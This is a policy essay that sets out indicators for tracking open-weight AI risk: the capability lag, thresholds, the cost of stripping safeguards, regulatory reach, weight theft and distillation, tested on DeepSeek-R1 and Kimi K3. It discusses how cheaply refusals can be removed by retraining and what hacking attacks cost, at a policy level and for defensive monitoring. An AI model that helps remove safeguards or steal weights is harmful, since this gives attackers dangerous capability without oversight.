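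For hacking, the measured lag is so close to the failure value that the choice of test decides the result. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months just passes, but the 5.7 months that Lyptus Research found across 291 tasks, according to The Decoder, just fails. For DeepSeek V4, AISI found a lag of five months on short hacking tasks, while CAISI put the model about eight months behind in overall ability, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Officials should therefore choose a set of tests in advance and keep using it, so that they can't pick whichever figure suits them.

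They also need to fix how many tokens each model may use. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. When it let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the usual rate of progress, a gain of this size would take

log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

The larger budget therefore made more difference than the whole lag. An open-weight model might gain less from extra tokens, but a patient attacker could plausibly catch up with the frontier by using more of them. Testing every model at both a low and a high budget would show how much the budget matters.

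A lag measured in months also doesn't show how far apart the models are in ability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If an open-weight model solves half the tasks, a closed model 400 points ahead would solve about 91 percent. The lag could stay at six months while the lead in points grew or shrank.

### A published model past a threshold

If a model with published weights reaches a capability threshold, people can use that capability without the safeguards that closed developers would add. One such model is enough for this, since anyone can copy the weights.

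The best measurement would be to run the closed developers' own threshold tests on the strongest open-weight model, after a skilled team had removed its refusals and tried to improve it. Outsiders can't fully do this today because some of the tests are private or classified.

A general ability score is a poor replacement for tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection in May 2025, partly because it might help someone make biological weapons. Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's general index, and a Qwen3 model that Alibaba published nine weeks later scores 145.8. If the general score were the test, the premise would have failed in July 2025. But the index doesn't measure whether Qwen3 could help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic had protected Opus 4 as a precaution. A result like this is a good reason to run the biology tests quickly, but it is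 only weak evidence of how they would turn out.

For hacking, Mythos Preview is a natural reference point because Anthropic withheld it from the public over that ability. Moonshot's figures suggest that K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, may have reached this level, but they need independent confirmation. Another sign is that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, probably because it considers the model's hacking ability serious.

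The threshold also has to stay fixed. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements in some cases after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If the indicator used the lowered requirement, the rival's release could prevent the warning it should have triggered. Officials can avoid this by comparing models with the thresholds as written on a particular date.

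No threshold covers a danger that nobody has thought of. A model may also pass the tests at release and become dangerous later, once somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to better tools.

### The cost of an unrestricted copy

A published model that crosses a threshold may still be no substitute for a closed one if people can't remove its safeguards or afford to run it.

The best benchmark for the cost of removing safeguards is the cost of an attack. If removal costs less than a single attack, it won't deter anyone who can pay for the rest of the attack. The altered model must also keep most of its dangerous ability, perhaps 90 percent, or the attacker has gained little. Removing refusals already costs close to nothing, since people can download versions that others have altered.

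Tests of whether clever prompts can defeat a model's refusals don't measure whether those refusals survive retraining. This limits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 may resist such prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. A better test would give a small team a fixed budget to retrain the model, then measure its refusals and remaining ability. This would still miss the protection gained by filtering knowledge out of the training data, because an attacker would have to supply that knowledge, which could cost much more than removing refusals.

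For the cost of running a model, the price of one attempt can be misleading. The useful figure is

cost per successful attack = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

At $100 an attempt, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts costs $1,000 per success. The failure value of $10,000 is a judgement about what a small criminal group without a wealthy backer could spend on one attack. Both readings in the table, from Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3-Flash and Epoch AI's Firefox exploits, are well below $10,000.

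These prices don't include the attacker's skill and time, or the target's defences. The money also often goes to a hosting company, which could notice the attack. If the model runs on a home computer, no hosting company is involved. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier AI within a year. If the same lag holds for hacking, a home computer could run a model with hacking abilities like Mythos Preview's by about April 2027.

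### Models that the rules can't reach

To measure accountability, officials would list every known model near a capability threshold and check two things for each. The developer must have a duty to assess the danger before release, and the regulator must be able to enforce that duty. The indicator is then

share within reach = models that meet both conditions ÷ all models on the list

The premise passes this measure only if the rules cover every developer, because a single developer outside them can publish a dangerous model for everyone. If the rules covered 19 of 20 developers, the share would be 95 percent, but the twentieth could still release its weights without any tests.

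The available data allow a rough measurement. Epoch AI's May 2026 table includes training-compute estimates for eight open-weight models that score above Opus 4 or at most three points below it. All eight took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so none used enough compute to count as a frontier model in California or to be presumed a systemic risk in the EU. Newer Chinese models may exceed the EU's threshold, but this measurement excludes duties that the Commission can't enforce.

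The result depends on which government's rules officials are considering. If Beijing adopts its draft export controls, China's rules might cover most of these models while California's still cover none. The indicator would also miss models that developers keep secret, and people who fine-tune or steal somebody else's model. A developer covered by the rules may still be free to publish its weights, as long as it has completed the required tests.

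### Security and thefts

A single confirmed theft of a dangerous model's weights would show that the premise has failed, even if the thief never publishes them.

Because states hide their thefts, officials also need a measurement that doesn't depend on detecting them. They can compare the security level a developer has reached with the level its most dangerous model needs. The outside estimates put leading companies around SL3, but a model that a state would want to steal needs at least SL4. A company with that gap is relying on capable attackers not to try hard, though the gap doesn't mean anyone has taken the weights.

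The reading is based on two informed guesses. Independent inspectors and the data on attempted thefts that Representative Khanna has requested would improve it, but neither would reveal a theft that the company had missed or a leak of the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

### What distillation achieves

Anthropic counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, so many people are probably trying to copy Claude. To learn whether they are succeeding, researchers would need to measure how much of the gap between the student model and the teacher model training closes. They should measure this on a dangerous skill, because style transferred much more easily than accuracy in the controlled experiments.

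Closing half the gap is a reasonable threshold for failure because it would leave defenders with far too little time. If abilities improve steadily, a student model that starts six months behind would then be only three months behind. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the gap a large student model closes in hacking or biology.

Outsiders could hardly calculate the yield for a commercial model. They would need two versions, one trained with the teacher's answers and one without, and only the developer could make both. Safety institutes could run the experiment on an existing open-weight model, with a closed developer's permission to use its answers. They would still miss abilities that the student's developer built through its own research, and such research can produce a substitute without any copying.

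### Why one failed part is enough

The premise holds only if all four parts hold. For example, strong security around a closed model doesn't make up for a public model with the same dangerous ability.

The readings for a substitute have to be combined differently. A substitute exists if a published model is past a threshold, its safeguards can be removed cheaply, and it is cheap to run. One of these alone may not be enough, since a dangerous model that nobody can afford to run is little use to an attacker. The lag and the yield of distillation mainly show how soon a substitute might appear.

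Four fairly safe assumptions can add up to a risky one. If each part had a 90 percent chance of holding for a year and they were independent, the chance that all four held would be

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66, or 66 percent

Each of the four would need about a 97.4 percent chance of holding for all four to hold with 90 percent probability. If each had a 90 percent chance again in the second year, the chance of all four holding for both years would fall to 43 percent.

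The parts of the premise probably do not fail independently, though. They fail together when a developer outside the rules publishes a dangerous model. Leveson notes that engineers often assume backup systems fail independently, and that many accidents have happened because one cause disabled several at once. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig, for example, had more than one means of stopping a blowout, but they shared a weakness.

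The chance that all four parts held would be 90 percent if they always failed together and 60 percent if no two ever failed in the same year. So 66 percent is near the bottom of the possible range, and shared causes would probably make the true figure higher for the same starting numbers.

Those starting numbers are only illustrative. Leveson distrusts such estimates for new technology and would ask instead whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She cites the batteries on Boeing's 787, which were expected to have a certain fault once in 10 million flight hours but had it twice in the first 52,000. By her test, all four parts of the premise need monitoring.

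### Testing the indicators on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

Two open-weight releases show how much warning the lag and threshold indicators could have given. The DeepSeek-R1 scores used here come from Epoch AI's May 2026 table, so officials at the time would have needed similar data of their own.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. That summer, Meta's Llama 3.1 had matched GPT-4o two months after GPT-4o's release. Officials who assumed the same lag would have expected an open-weight model as good as o1-preview by mid-November. DeepSeek published R1, which scores 139.9 to o1-preview's 136.0, on January 20, 2025. Officials using the indicator would have had four months' notice. Their forecast would have been two months too early, which is preferable to being late in a warning system.

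The first open-weight model to beat the full version of o1, which scores 142.8, seems to have been the Qwen3 model of July 2025, more than seven months after OpenAI released o1. On the day of R1's release, the lag would have looked alarmingly short, because o1 was the first closed model with at least R1's score and had come out only five weeks earlier. But R1 scored lower than o1, so it had not caught up.

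Counting back from R1 gives a lag of five weeks because o1 jumped well past R1's level. Counting forward from o1 gives seven months, which is how long defenders had before an open-weight model matched it. The forward count is therefore better for judging preparation time, but it can't be completed until an open-weight model catches up. Until then, officials can only say that the lag is at least the time elapsed so far.

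R1 would probably not have triggered the threshold indicator. It scores below Opus 4, which Anthropic placed under stricter protection four months later. Those scores measure general ability, so officials would still have needed a biology test to be sure.

Kimi K3 caused more alarm. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described worry in Silicon Valley and Washington on the day of the model's release, July 16, 2026. Its results on tests of dangerous skills were less alarming. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, much closer to Opus 4.6's 16 than to Mythos Preview's 22.

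The backward count is misleading here too. Mythos Preview was the first closed model in AISI's results to average at least 17 steps, and Anthropic had announced it just over three months before Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 had averaged one step fewer out of 32, the comparison would have been with Opus 4.6, which was more than five months old, and the lag would have been two months longer. Counting forward avoids this problem because Kimi K3 clearly hadn't matched Mythos Preview.

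Kimi K3 didn't cross the threshold if Mythos Preview sets it. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. But ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed at most once in about 15 percent of such tests. Kimi K3's failure to gain full control in any ExploitBench task is stronger evidence that it fell short.

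UK AISI and CAISI published these results on July 23, four days before the planned release of the weights. They had those four days only because Moonshot offered the model through its own service first. Testing a closed frontier model gave much earlier warning. Mythos Preview's results in April showed that a model could complete the attack, so officials could have begun preparing then for an open-weight model to do the same. Based on AISI's lag of four to seven months, they would have expected one between August and November. Kimi K3's single success came about three weeks before that period began.

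### Why a short lag doesn't prove failure

Llama 3.1 quickly caught up with GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, but few people would say the premise failed then, because neither model was especially dangerous. The lag between closed and open-weight models measures how quickly open-weight developers follow, but not whether closed models have reached a dangerous level.

A simple sum combines the two:

time until a dangerous model is public = time until closed models reach the threshold + lag

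If closed models are a year away from a threshold and open models lag them by one month, officials have 13 months before open models reach it. If closed models passed the threshold six months ago, a seven-month lag leaves officials only one month, so the second case is more urgent despite its longer lag.

A lag can also shrink because closed developers have slowed down, or because the tests have become too easy to separate strong models. Neither makes open-weight models more dangerous. A longer lag wouldn't help once a published model had crossed the threshold, because the threshold doesn't move with the closed frontier. An open-weight model could be two years behind the best closed one and still be able to help someone build a biological weapon.
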